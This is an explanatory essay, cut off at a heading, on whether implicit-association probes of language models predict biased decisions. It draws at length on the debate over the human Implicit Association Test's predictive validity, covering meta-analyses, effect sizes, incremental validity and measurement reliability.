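# Do Implicit Association Probes of Language Models Predict Their Behavior?

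## What is an association probe, and what would it mean for it to predict behavior?

An association probe is an indirect test of which attributes a language model links to which social groups. Many such probes imitate the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task that psychologists introduced in 1998 to infer how strongly a person associates, for example, Black faces with unpleasant words. Researchers began giving similar tasks to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when the models started to pass direct tests of prejudice. Researchers disagree about whether a model's score on such a task predicts how it will treat people.

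In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 questions that invite a stereotype but supply too little information to answer. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly replied that it could not tell. It also treated social groups almost alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions, and earlier work had found that it mostly refused to agree with stereotyped statements. But when the researchers asked it to write "black" or "white" after each of sixteen words, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

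Some models newer than GPT-4 show the same pattern. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, showed no bias under direct questioning. In word lists, however, they mostly paired the negative words with "transgender" and the positive ones with "cisgender". Not every model shows such a gap. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) is a benchmark that hints at a person's group through typical characteristics. When the question was ambiguous, all eight open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained parameters) showed more bias under hints than under explicit labels, but the closed models scored nearly the same either way.

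Bai and colleagues offer their probe as a "first indicator" of discrimination that nobody has yet found. They argue that nobody can list every decision a model might get wrong. That list would be long. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander and Li (2026) went through the 17 domains of daily activity in the American Time Use Survey. They collected 506 decision scenarios in which persona agents, language models told to act as a person with a given background, showed significant bias. They then had 500 participants make a total of 8,010 choices between scenarios to judge which ones most deserved further study.

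Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) put the cost of running *AgentFairBench*, their benchmark of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions, at under ten dollars a model. The harder part is thinking of the decisions in advance and writing realistic cases for each. A short word list would spare evaluators much of that work, provided a model's score on it predicts the model's behavior in decisions that nobody has audited.

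### How the human test works

A person taking the race IAT uses two keys to sort Black faces, white faces, pleasant words and unpleasant words, and is not asked what they think about race. After practicing on faces alone and words alone, the person sorts all four kinds together, with white faces and pleasant words on the left key and Black faces and unpleasant words on the right. The faces then switch keys. After practicing the new arrangement, the person sorts everything again, with Black faces and pleasant words on the left key and white faces and unpleasant words on the right. Half the participants do the two pairings in the opposite order.

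The test assumes that if two categories already go together in a person's mind, sorting will be easier and faster when they share a key than when they have different keys. Mistakes also add to the measured time, because the person must correct each one before going on.

The score, called *D*, is the difference between the mean response times under the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all the response times together. Here is an invented example with four responses per pairing, where a real test collects about 60:

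| Categories that share a key | Response times (milliseconds) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| White + pleasant; Black + unpleasant | 500, 600, 800, 900 | 700 |
| Black + pleasant; white + unpleasant | 600, 700, 850, 1,050 | 800 |

The second pairing slowed this person by 100 milliseconds. The eight times have a standard deviation of about 183 milliseconds, so *D* is 100/183, or roughly 0.55. If someone else took exactly twice as long on every item, the raw difference would double to 200 milliseconds, which looks like twice the bias, but the standard deviation would also double and *D* would stay at 0.55.

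Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, introduced the division to deal with this problem. In their data from an IAT about George W. Bush and Al Gore, the slowest twentieth of respondents appeared, on raw means, to favor their own candidate about six times as strongly as the fastest twentieth did. With *D* the ratio fell to 1.4. The full scoring procedure averages two *D* scores, one from the shorter blocks of trials and one from the longer blocks. They compared candidate scores on seven criteria, including agreement with self-reports and resistance to differences in response speed. None of the criteria measured behavior toward other people, so evidence that *D* predicts discrimination has to come from other studies.

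*D* can range from −2 to 2. Cummins and Hussey (2025) report in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* that the public website Project Implicit long treated 0.15 as the threshold for a weak bias, 0.35 for a moderate one and 0.65 for a strong one. By these thresholds, the invented respondent would be moderately biased. On the test's first public website, the labels followed statisticians' conventions for small, medium and large effects and did not mark the score at which people begin to discriminate.

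In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) recommend that "implicit" mean only "indirectly measured", because researchers can agree far more easily on whether a test is indirect than on whether a mental process is automatic or unconscious. This definition also suits language models, since it is hard to say what "unconscious" would mean for them. The test's procedure is harder to transfer. The human test compares response times, whereas the Word Association Test, a prompt-based probe from Bai and colleagues, records only which word the model chooses.

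### What prediction means

With an explicit measure, the evaluator asks a person or model directly about their attitudes, beliefs or intentions. The criterion is the behavior a test is supposed to predict, such as which applicants an employer invites to interview. Predictive validity is how well test scores predict the criterion.

Researchers usually report how well a test predicts a criterion as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the test score and the criterion have no linear relationship, and at 1 they rise together along an exact straight line. Values in between are easier to interpret as the share of people above the median on the test who are also above the median on the criterion. If the two measures jointly follow a bell curve, that share is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

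| *r* | Of those above the median on the test, share also above it on the criterion | Share of variance in the criterion that the test accounts for (*r*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 25% |

A test with *r* = 0.1 does only slightly better than a coin flip. Even at 0.5, a third of the people the test places in the upper half belong in the lower half. In humans, *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a meta-analysis of 122 research reports, found an average correlation of .274 between the IAT and behavior, judgments and physiological reactions, slightly below the row for 0.3.

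A correlation also needs many cases. In studies of people, each case is a person. In studies of language models, a case may be a single response, a stereotype or a whole model, and a correlation at one of these levels may not hold at another. For example, a probe might identify the most biased of ten models but fail to predict which of one model's answers will be biased.

Incremental validity is how much a test improves prediction beyond simpler or more direct measures. It can be tiny even when the test's predictive validity is respectable. Suppose a model's answers about what it would do correlate at 0.4 with its decisions, and so account for 16% of the variance, while an association probe correlates with those decisions at 0.3. If the two measures are uncorrelated, adding the probe raises the variance explained to 25%. If they correlate with each other at 0.6, adding the probe raises it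 to only 16.6%, a gain of 0.6 percentage points.

### Four kinds of behavior to predict

A figure for predictive validity means little without knowing the criterion, the outcome being predicted. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, report high predictive validity for a metric based on how likely a model is to continue a prompt with one word or another. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, scores on the metric had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the model's own ratings of how pleasant 399 words are. That is a strong result about words, but it doesn't test whether the metric predicts decisions about people. Researchers who want to test that can choose from four kinds of criterion, each less similar to the probe than the last.

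The behavior closest to the probe is a decision that mirrors the probe's wording. Bai and colleagues had models write short profiles of a Black and a white preschooler who enter a drawing competition, then suggest which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". This is a relative decision, because giving one child "joyful" means giving the other "painful". An unbiased model would give the Black child "painful" half the time. The researchers concede that the similarity to the probe may limit how well the task represents real use. A correlation between the two could mean that associations influence decisions, or only that a model answers two very similar questions in the same way.

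When a model judges a case file, it also has real evidence to consider, which can outweigh the association. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, built 192 files for university admission, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid, each with four kinds of legitimate evidence. The model scored the same file under different Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and some common. Files that are identical except for a cue to group membership are called matched profiles, and any consistent difference in their scores must come from the cue.

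A weakness of matched profiles is that a model given one résumé under four names may well treat the request as a test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) therefore includes sets in which the qualifications vary along with the names, balanced so that the effect of race can still be estimated across many sets. It also includes sets that differ only in a hobby or a neighborhood, to measure how much an irrelevant detail changes the verdict.

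In a multi-step agent task, the model searches, calls tools and makes a series of smaller choices before anything happens to the person concerned. Bias could enter at any of these steps, for instance when the agent chooses whose file to check further. There is less evidence about bias in such tasks than paper titles suggest. Morla and colleagues set up four conditions of increasing agency, but each is a single call to the model, and even where the model may request more information, it receives none. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) does test agents that take actions, and their performance dropped by up to 26.2% under some demographic personas, but those personas were assigned to the agents themselves, not to people they were judging.

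Recorded outcomes in deployment, such as who got the interview, the loan or the hospital bed, are furthest from an association probe. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identifies a stage in recruiting where such records would arise, when software scores job openings against candidates' profiles before any human contact. A system that counts as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act would leave documented decisions at that stage, and one could use them to compute the selection rates that matter to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The paper's experiments only simulate this stage. In real records, the source of a bias would also be hard to isolate, as *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out, because commercial hiring systems often combine parts from several vendors.

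The further a behavior is from the probe, the more it depends on causes unrelated to the association, so we should expect the correlation between them to be weaker. Bai and colleagues observe that tests closer to the decision in question predict it better. Unfortunately, people care about the behaviors further from the probe.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers easily confuse three claims: that a model holds an association, that its decisions are biased, and that the association predicts the bias. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, treats word association, generated text and decision-making as manifestations of implicit bias. This is a natural way to sort the literature, but it assumes that all three have a common cause.

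The first two claims can be true while the third is false. Suppose three models have association scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, where zero means no bias, and in a relative decision they make the stereotyped choice 60%, 55% and 60% of the time, where 50% means no bias. All three models hold the association and decide unfairly, but the correlation between their association scores and their rates of stereotyped choices is zero. An evaluator who used the probe to pick the fairest model would pick the first, even though the second makes the fairest decisions.

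The results of Bai and colleagues show something similar. Averaged over eight models, they found significant word-association bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes and significant decision bias for 19 of 21, but the exceptions differ. The probe found no bias about Asian and Hispanic names, although decisions about both were biased. It did find bias about Buddhism and body weight, where decisions showed no significant bias. These cases are far too few to settle anything, and a yes-or-no count ignores the size of each bias. The researchers tested the third claim separately from these totals, by having GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt.

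*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten instruments to ten frontier models and found mainly that tests can all detect bias and still rank the models differently. A correlation across models depends on how the models score relative to one another, so agreement that bias exists is no evidence of such a correlation.

The first claim can also hold without the second. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied how several open-weight models internally represent a user's expertise. Gender, race and socioeconomic status shifted that representation even where the models' outputs showed no disparity between groups. When the researchers altered the representation, the outputs could change too. This is evidence that the association can influence a decision when it is deliberately altered, but it doesn't show that the association does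 so in ordinary use.

A probe could predict biased decisions even if the association it measures doesn't cause them, because the same training data could have produced both. In that case, removing the association would not fix the decisions. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports lower scores on some word-association tests when models reason before they answer. A developer who wants to know whether hiring recommendations also improved would have to measure the recommendations.

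## How well does the Implicit Association Test predict discrimination by people?

In September 2000, researchers published the first study to compare IAT scores with something outside the test, namely activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. Since then, more than two hundred reports have compared scores with behavior, such as how far a participant sits from a Black stranger or which applicants a manager invites to interview. Most of these studies are small and their results vary widely, so the debate has centered on three meta-analyses, which pool many studies to estimate an average correlation.

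### Three averages

The 2009 meta-analysis by Greenwald and colleagues, the source of the 0.274 given earlier, covered 14,900 people and nine domains, from consumer choices to drug use. Explicit measures predicted behavior better overall, averaging 0.361, and they beat the IAT in seven of the nine domains. For Black–White relations, however, the IAT averaged 0.236 and explicit measures only 0.117, a difference the researchers attributed to people managing the impression they make when the topic is sensitive. This result mattered most for discrimination because it suggested that the IAT can predict behavior in an area where questionnaires do so poorly.

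Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, re-examined race and ethnicity alone. They found an average correlation of 0.14 for the IAT and 0.12 for explicit measures, and concluded that the test "provides little insight into who will discriminate against whom".

*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2019) is the largest of the three, with 36,071 participants and many kinds of social group, including those defined by gender, age, sexuality and illness. The average correlation was 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.11), the lowest of the three. Anthony Greenwald, who introduced the IAT, co-wrote the paper, so this low average does not come from the test's opponents.

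| Meta-analysis | Behavior covered | Research reports | Average for the IAT | Average for explicit measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues (2009) | Nine domains | 122 | 0.274 | 0.361 |
| The same, Black–White relations only | Behavior and judgments involving race | 32 samples | 0.236 | 0.117 |
| Oswald and colleagues (2013) | Race and ethnicity | 46 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Kurdi and colleagues (2019) | All social groups | 217 | 0.10 | 0.15 for attitudes, 0.08 for stereotypes |

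By the bell-curve formula given earlier, a correlation of 0.236 means that 58% of people who score above the median on the IAT are also above the median in discrimination. With a correlation of 0.10, the share is 53%.

### Why the first two disagree

For Black–White relations, the average correlation is 0.148 in the 2013 dataset and 0.236 in the 2009 dataset. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, compared the two datasets to find out why. In both, 100 correlations appear in identical form and average 0.259, so the difference comes from the remaining correlations.

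Most of the difference between the two meta-analyses' results comes from their rules for including a correlation. The 2009 team required a reason to expect one. They included correlations between a test of attitudes toward a group and favorable or unfavorable behavior toward that group, and between a test of a stereotype and judgments that fit the stereotype. They also included other correlations if the researchers who ran the study had explained why they expected them. Oswald and colleagues included any correlation "where the criterion arguably measured some form of discrimination", whether or not there was a reason to expect it. The 2015 reanalysis identified 52 correlations that met only the broader rule, and they averaged 0.025.

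When a sample produced several correlations, the 2009 team averaged them into a single number before pooling the studies. The 2013 team kept every correlation and used a statistical model that accounts for some of them coming from the same people.

An invented study shows what these choices do. Fifty white participants take the race IAT, and the researchers then measure four outcomes:

| Outcome | Correlation with the IAT | 2009 rule | 2013 rule |
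|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting farther from a Black partner | 0.30 | Admit | Admit |
| Coldness toward a Black partner | 0.20 | Admit | Admit |
| Friendliness toward a white partner | −0.05 | Leave out | Admit |
| Judging a Black student better at sport than at study | 0.00 | Leave out | Admit |
| What the study contributes | | One value, 0.25 | Four values, averaging 0.11 |

The 2009 rule leaves out the last outcome because the test measures liking, while the outcome concerns a stereotype. It leaves out the outcome involving the white partner because the researchers expected no correlation there. In this example, the choice of which outcomes to include accounts for nearly all of the difference in results. The first two outcomes average 0.25 whether an analyst combines them beforehand or lets the statistical model do it. But combining them beforehand hides how much they vary, so the analyst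 can't learn which behaviors the test predicts best.

In real studies, researchers often split a sample into subgroups and computed a correlation for each, which gave Oswald and colleagues further choices in their 2013 analysis. For one set of studies, the 2009 analysis used 14 correlations averaging 0.143, while the 2013 analysis used 38 averaging 0.070. It also added newer studies and corrected errors, including a result based on fabricated data.

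When Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek applied the 2009 rules to the 2013 data, the average correlation for Black–White relations rose to 0.204, close to the original 0.236. They accept that both sets of rules are defensible. The narrower 2009 rules test whether the IAT predicts what it should in theory, while the broader 2013 rules also check that it doesn't predict what it shouldn't.

The narrow rule has a weakness, though, because researchers can write down an expectation after seeing the result. Kurdi and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.13 in studies that focused on the link between the IAT and behavior, without looking for conditions that alter it, and 0.05 in studies that reported the link only incidentally. They could not tell whether the focused studies were better designed or whether researchers had presented a chance finding as the main one.

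The results for white partners are also hard for the test's defenders to explain. In the 2013 data, 33 correlations concerned behavior toward white people only, and they averaged −0.02. Yet a race IAT score depends as much on how a person evaluates white people as on how they evaluate Black people. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek concede that researchers had no strong theoretical basis for expecting no correlation with behavior toward white people. The broad average seems the better guide for forecasting discrimination when the forecaster does not know beforehand which behaviors will correlate with the score.

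Researchers have also disagreed about whether to count brain scans as evidence of discrimination. In the 2013 data, the IAT correlated at 0.42 with brain activity, but only 0.14 with behavior toward another person and 0.07 with subtle behavior such as posture. Oswald and colleagues argue that including scans inflated the 2009 average. They are clearly right that a difference in brain activity isn't discrimination unless some behavior follows from it.

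### The spread behind the average

The correlation varies widely between studies, so the average of 0.10 describes few of them. Kurdi and colleagues calculated a 90% prediction interval of −0.14 to 0.32, the range in which the true correlation of a new study should usually fall. People with higher bias scores may therefore discriminate slightly less in some settings. The researchers argue that any single figure would mislead, and that it is more useful to ask when the correlation is high.

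The setting made little difference, with an average of 0.10 in laboratories and 0.09 both in the field and online. How researchers measured behavior mattered more. The average was 0.15 when participants rated two groups against each other, but 0.05 when researchers recorded behavior toward the non-stigmatized group alone.

The team then picked out the 13 studies that focused on the link with behavior, compared behavior toward two groups, used a standard IAT or one close variant, used attributes that are true opposites, and chose a behavior closely matched to the test. Their average was 0.37. As the team loosened these criteria, the average fell to 0.23, then 0.13, and then 0.10 for the whole collection. Six studies that did badly on these criteria averaged 0.02.

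The correlation of 0.37 is encouraging but probably overstates how well the test predicts discrimination. The researchers combined these conditions after finding that each was associated with higher correlations in the same data, so new studies would have to confirm the result. The matching condition is especially doubtful, because it predicted higher correlations when the coders knew a study's results but not when a coder was blind to them. The confidence interval is also wide, from 0.18 to 0.54.

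Many of the original studies, whose median sample was 40 people, were too small to show much on their own. A study of that size has only a 14% chance of detecting a correlation as low as the 2013 average, and reliably detects only correlations of about 0.43 or higher. Kurdi and colleagues write that many of these studies "should never have been undertaken".

Publication bias, a concern because the studies are small, does not seem to have inflated the correlations. If journals printed only significant results, chance would tend to make published correlations higher than unpublished ones. Instead, published correlations averaged 0.09 and unpublished ones 0.15, and a statistical model of selective publication fit the data no better than a model without it. The researchers had also asked 183 authors for missing data and received it from 134, so their collection includes many results that never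 appeared in print.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, a prominent critic of the IAT who writes the blog Replication Index, came to the same view on this point. In *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT*, he reanalyzed the race IAT results from this collection, keeping only samples of at least 100 people. This left 235 correlations from 21 studies, with a median of 0.07, compared with 0.04 in the smaller samples. He found no sign of publication bias. Small samples therefore don't explain the low average.

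### Do small correlations matter?

Oswald and colleagues called the IAT a poor predictor. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied that even the lower estimate implies enough discrimination to matter to society, because a small bias can affect many people or the same person repeatedly. Both camps had outside interests. Greenwald and Nosek were officers of the nonprofit Project Implicit, and Oswald, Mitchell and Tetlock consulted for a company that offers services on the legal uses of social science.

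To show the effect on many people, the 2015 paper uses the example of a hypothetical city whose police officers all take a race IAT. Its profiling data come from New York, where police stopped on average 38.2% more of each precinct's Black population than of its white population, with a standard deviation of 38.4 points across 76 precincts. If IAT scores correlate with profiling at *r*, then a difference of two standard deviations in score goes with an expected difference of 2*r* standard deviations in profiling. At *r* = 0.148, that is 0.296 × 38.4, or 11.4 points. The paper compares a force in which every officer scores one standard deviation above the mean with one in which every officer scores one below. In the second force, the gap between Black and white stops would be smaller by 9,976 stops a year (5.7% of all stops) at *r* = 0.148, and by 15,908 at *r* = 0.236.

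Suppose members of a majority get through each of a series of evaluations unharmed with probability *p*ₘ, and members of a minority with probability *p*ₙ. After *k* evaluations, the gap between the shares of each group who have never been harmed is *p*ₘᵏ − *p*ₙᵏ. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the correlation between group and outcome in a single evaluation is only 0.041, but the gap grows from one percentage point after one evaluation to 4.7 points after five and 17.4 points after 25.

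The paper offers two further comparisons. American courts have long used a four-fifths rule, under which a hiring process may count as discriminatory if a protected group succeeds less than 80% as often as another group. If the groups are equal in size and half of all applicants succeed, that threshold corresponds to a correlation of 0.111. The second comparison is an aspirin trial that its organizers stopped early because the benefit was so clear. Aspirin cut the rate of heart attacks from 2.16% to 1.27%, a correlation of 0.035. Among American men aged 50 or older, that reduction would mean about 420,000 fewer heart attacks over five years.

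*Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015), the critics' reply, argues that the IAT explains at most a small part of the variance in laboratory discrimination in every meta-analysis, regardless of how the researchers coded the data. It also argues that the thought experiments extrapolate far beyond the laboratory and rest on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions".

The police example relies on such assumptions. It requires that a correlation found mostly in laboratories hold for officers on the street. It also uses differences between precincts to represent differences between officers, although neighborhoods differ for many other reasons. To show what a less biased force would achieve, it also requires that lower scores cause fewer stops. The aspirin trial could support a causal claim because researchers decided at random who took the drug, whereas IAT scores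 are not randomly assigned.

A more basic problem with the four-fifths rule and the repeated evaluations is that their correlations describe how strongly a person's group is related to what happens to that person. The IAT's correlation instead describes how well a decision-maker's score predicts that decision-maker's behavior. The first can be large even when the second is zero. If every manager in a country discriminated to exactly the same degree, the harm could be enormous, but there would be no differences between managers for the IAT to predict.

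Kurdi and colleagues make this mistake in the later meta-analysis. They imagine an equally qualified man and woman applying for each of the 5.7 million jobs open in the United States in March 2017, and calculate that a correlation of 0.10 between implicit gender bias and hiring decisions would give 3.36 million jobs to men and 2.34 million to women. But a correlation of 0.10 does not imply this gap. Suppose the half of employers with higher bias scores choose the man 55% of the time, and the other half choose him 45% of the time. The correlation between being in the higher-scoring half and choosing the man is then exactly 0.10, yet men and women get 2.85 million jobs each.

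The small-effects argument establishes that slight disparities can add up to serious harm, but not that IAT scores account for much of that harm. The critics show that evidence is missing, but this doesn't prove that the effects are absent. Primbs and Pennington (2022) argue more generally, in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, that researchers who call a small effect important need to support this with evidence.

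Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek also argue that the 2013 data imply more predictive power than the average correlation of 0.148 suggests. Squaring that average gives 2.2% of the variance in behavior. Because the correlation differs between settings, squaring it in each setting before averaging gives more weight to the high correlations and raises the figure to 4.4%. The higher figure fairly describes how much the scores and behavior vary together, but a forecaster could use the extra 2.2 points only by knowing in advance how strong the correlation is in each setting.

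The two sides largely agree that the IAT should not be used to identify individuals who are likely to discriminate. The 2015 paper itself warns against this because the test's modest reliability and small correlations with behavior would produce too many mistakes.

### What the IAT adds to asking people directly

Even a weak predictor is useful if it improves on the predictions from a questionnaire alone. Oswald and colleagues estimated how much the IAT adds. In studies of race, a feeling thermometer, on which people rate how warmly they feel toward a group, accounted for 1.2% of the variance in behavior, and adding the IAT raised this to 3.2%. In studies of other ethnic groups, questions that researchers wrote for their own study accounted for 5.8%, and the IAT added one percentage point.

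The gain therefore depends partly on how good the questions are. In the race and intergroup studies of the 2009 meta-analysis, explicit measures correlated with behavior at only about 0.12. Two other meta-analyses of explicit prejudice had found correlations of 0.24 and 0.26. Oswald and colleagues point out that the IAT would not have beaten explicit measures in any domain if the questionnaires had predicted behavior that well. Most of the questions they reviewed were about groups in general and poorly matched to the behavior under study.

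Measurement error can also make the IAT appear to add more than it does. Suppose people have a single attitude toward a group, and it correlates with their behavior at 0.4. A questionnaire measures this attitude with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in its scores reflects the attitude and the rest is noise. The IAT measures the same attitude with a reliability of 0.5. If a researcher enters both scores in an ordinary regression, the IAT receives a standardized weight of 0.13. It receives this weight because it compensates for some of the noise in the questionnaire, but the researcher could mistake the weight for evidence of a separate, implicit attitude.

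*Re-assessing the incremental predictive validity of Implicit Association Tests* warns that most earlier work used regressions of this kind, which can produce many false claims that the IAT adds predictive power. Structural equation modeling can avoid this problem by estimating the noise in each measure and separating it from the attitude.

Kurdi and colleagues used that method and still found a weight of 0.14 for implicit measures and 0.11 for explicit ones. They rightly call the result tentative, since only 20% of the studies reported how consistent their implicit measure was, and only 33% did so for the explicit one. They had to fill in the missing values by drawing at random from a distribution fitted to the known ones.

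Schimmack looked at 21 individual studies instead. The largest asked 1,057 people about their vote in the 2008 presidential election between Barack Obama and John McCain. The race IAT correlated with their choice at 0.17, but its weight was 0.00 in a statistical model that included political orientation and explicit attitudes. Another study measured how much contact people had with Black Americans. The IAT's correlation with contact was 0.14 in size, compared with 0.27 and 0.31 for two explicit measures, and the IAT again added nothing detectable when he analyzed the three measures together.

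These are the best two studies in his review, and they are evidence against incremental validity. But votes and acquaintances are imperfect measures of discrimination, because people had many reasons to prefer McCain and contact depends on where a person lives. Several of the other studies were even less suitable. Some had tested Black participants and asked about discrimination they had suffered, which cannot show whether the IAT predicts who discriminates.

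Schimmack also overstates how rare proper tests are. He cites Kurdi and colleagues as finding only 13 studies that focused mainly on the link between the IAT and behavior, but 13 is the number of studies that met all five of their conditions. Studies that focused mainly on that link supplied 1,263 of the 2,240 correlations in their data.

He also argues more broadly, on Replication Index, that the IAT gives no evidence of attitudes that people cannot report, because IAT scores and self-reports of racial attitudes are highly correlated once one corrects for measurement error. The psychologists Yoav Bar-Anan and Michelangelo Vianello have disputed this in print, defending the view that indirect measures capture something distinct from self-reports. Part of the disagreement is about whether indirect measures resemble one another because they reflect the same implicit attitude or only because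 of features the tasks have in common.

### The newest tests

Two recent projects avoid the problem of tiny samples. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) analyzed data from more than 100,000 people on 250 outcomes in ten domains. The best of the four measures was the Single-Category IAT, which tests associations with one group instead of contrasting two. It predicted outcomes better than the standard IAT and added more predictive power to explicit measures. In the collection of Kurdi and colleagues, by contrast, the standard IAT averaged 0.10, while a mixed set of variants that included the single-category test averaged 0.06. The newer comparison deserves more weight on this point because it measures the single-category test separately and draws on far more people.

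The other project is an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes and discriminatory outcomes*, tested 2,114 white Americans. The team includes Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the 2013 critique, Eric Uhlmann, who co-wrote the 2009 meta-analysis, and Vianello. According to *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, a reanalysis of the data, the study used four implicit measures, four explicit measures and four behavioral tasks, with structural equation models that the team had specified in advance. Using several measures of each kind makes it easier to separate an attitude from the noise of any one test.

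In *Willful Incompetence* (2025), a response on Replication Index, Schimmack says the collaboration claims that the IAT validly measures racial bias, predicts behavior such as trusting a partner with money, and is distinct from self-report. He objects that the team never addressed the possibility of quirks shared across tasks. In *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), he adds that the team lacked a critic trained in psychometrics, the statistics of psychological measurement. Mitchell and Tetlock were on the team, but their earlier criticism centered on prediction, so their presence does not answer that complaint.

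If he is right, the collaboration has not shown that people hold a separate implicit attitude. The IAT might still improve a forecast, as a second noisy measure of the same attitude does in the regression example above. It is harder to say how much it would improve forecasts of hiring or policing, because the collaboration measured discrimination only in laboratory tasks.

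## Why can a measure of bias say little about what one person will do?

The average correlation between IAT scores and behavior is about 0.10, but this doesn't prove that the attitudes behind the scores matter equally little. The test may measure the attitude poorly, or the attitude may be the wrong one for the behavior. The score may also reflect a person's surroundings more than the person, or associations may do little to cause behavior at all. Each explanation has defenders among psychologists, and each has different implications for predicting behavior from a score.

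### Noise in the test and in the behavior

If people's scores change at random from one occasion to the next, the scores can't closely track anything else. The less reliable two measures are, the more noise shrinks the correlation between them:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

Noise in two measures shrinks the correlation between them, an effect psychologists call attenuation. Suppose an attitude correlates with discrimination at 0.20, but half of the variation in each measure is noise. Researchers will then observe a correlation of only 0.20 × √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.10.

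A reliability of 0.50 is realistic for the IAT. In their 2021 recommendations, Greenwald and colleagues report that when people took the same test twice, their scores correlated at 0.50 on average across 58 studies. Race IATs have often been less reliable. Replication Index's *Defund Implicit Bias Research* (2020) cites a retest correlation of 0.4 within a few hours, and of 0.22 to 0.30 within a few days in the largest study. Shortened tests, which are common in online research, may partly explain these lower correlations. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* cites a study in which the race IAT had a retest correlation of 0.44 over two months, compared with 0.88 for people's own reports of their racial preferences.

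At a reliability of 0.50, the 95% margin of error around one person's score is about 1.4 standard deviations either way, which is wide enough to move an average scorer into the highest or lowest tenth.

Averaging several tests makes the measure of bias much more reliable. Greenwald and colleagues describe data in which the average of eight IATs, taken over two years, had a reliability of 0.89. The standard formula for averaging gives the same figure if each test has a reliability of 0.50, since (8 × 0.50)/(1 + 7 × 0.50) = 0.89. But averaging the tests doesn't reduce the noise in the measure of behavior. If that measure still has a reliability of 0.50, the true correlation of 0.20 appears as 0.13 instead of 0.10.

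The noise in the behavior has received much less attention. Kurdi and colleagues complain that researchers chose their behavioral measures ad hoc and never established their reliability. A single act is especially noisy, because a manager's decision about one applicant also depends on her mood, the time of day and the other applicants. Suppose an attitude correlates at 0.30 with a person's general tendency to discriminate, the test has a reliability of 0.50 and a single decision has a reliability of 0.20. The test will then correlate at 0.09 with one decision and at 0.18, about twice as high, with the average of ten decisions.

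However, noise can't fully explain the low correlation. For noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.50 to an observed 0.10, the reliabilities of the two measures would have to multiply to 0.04. If the test had a reliability of 0.50, the behavioral measure would need a reliability of 0.08, which would make it almost worthless. More plausible reliabilities suggest a true correlation two or perhaps three times the observed one.

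A retest correlation treats real changes in a person as noise, so it may overstate how much noise contributes to a low correlation between attitude and behavior. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva, in *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical “Anomalies”?*, distinguish stability over time from internal consistency, the agreement among different parts of one test on one occasion. Greenwald and colleagues put the IAT's average internal consistency at 0.80. If a study measures attitude and behavior in the same session, 0.80 is the better figure for the formula, and noise explains less of a low correlation. If the behavior comes weeks later, changes in the person's state will make the prediction less accurate, however well the test measured the earlier state.

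Some error is systematic. People differ in how quickly they switch between sorting rules, and these differences can raise a test's reliability even though they have nothing to do with race. Chequer and Quinn (2021) examined four IATs and attributed over 50% of the variance to random error, about 30% to the method and less than 20% to a lasting trait. Schimmack, in *Open Communication about the invalidity of the race IAT*, also estimates that about 20% of the variance in the race IAT reflects racial preferences. His estimate depends on the statistical model. In one dataset it was 43% when he assumed that IAT variants share no method-related error, and 22% when he allowed for shared error. The second model also fit the data better. If 20% is right, a score correlates with the attitude at only √0.20, or 0.45. A true correlation of 0.20 between the attitude and behavior would then shrink to 0.09,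 even if researchers measured the behavior perfectly.

Most people who take the race IAT show a preference for white people, but this result, the test's most famous, does not answer this criticism. *Are we capturing individual differences?* describes a "reliability paradox" in experimental psychology. Researchers favor tasks that produce the same effect in nearly everyone, but a task on which people hardly differ is bad at telling them apart. A test can therefore show clearly that a group is biased on average and still rank its members poorly.

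### A general attitude and a specific act

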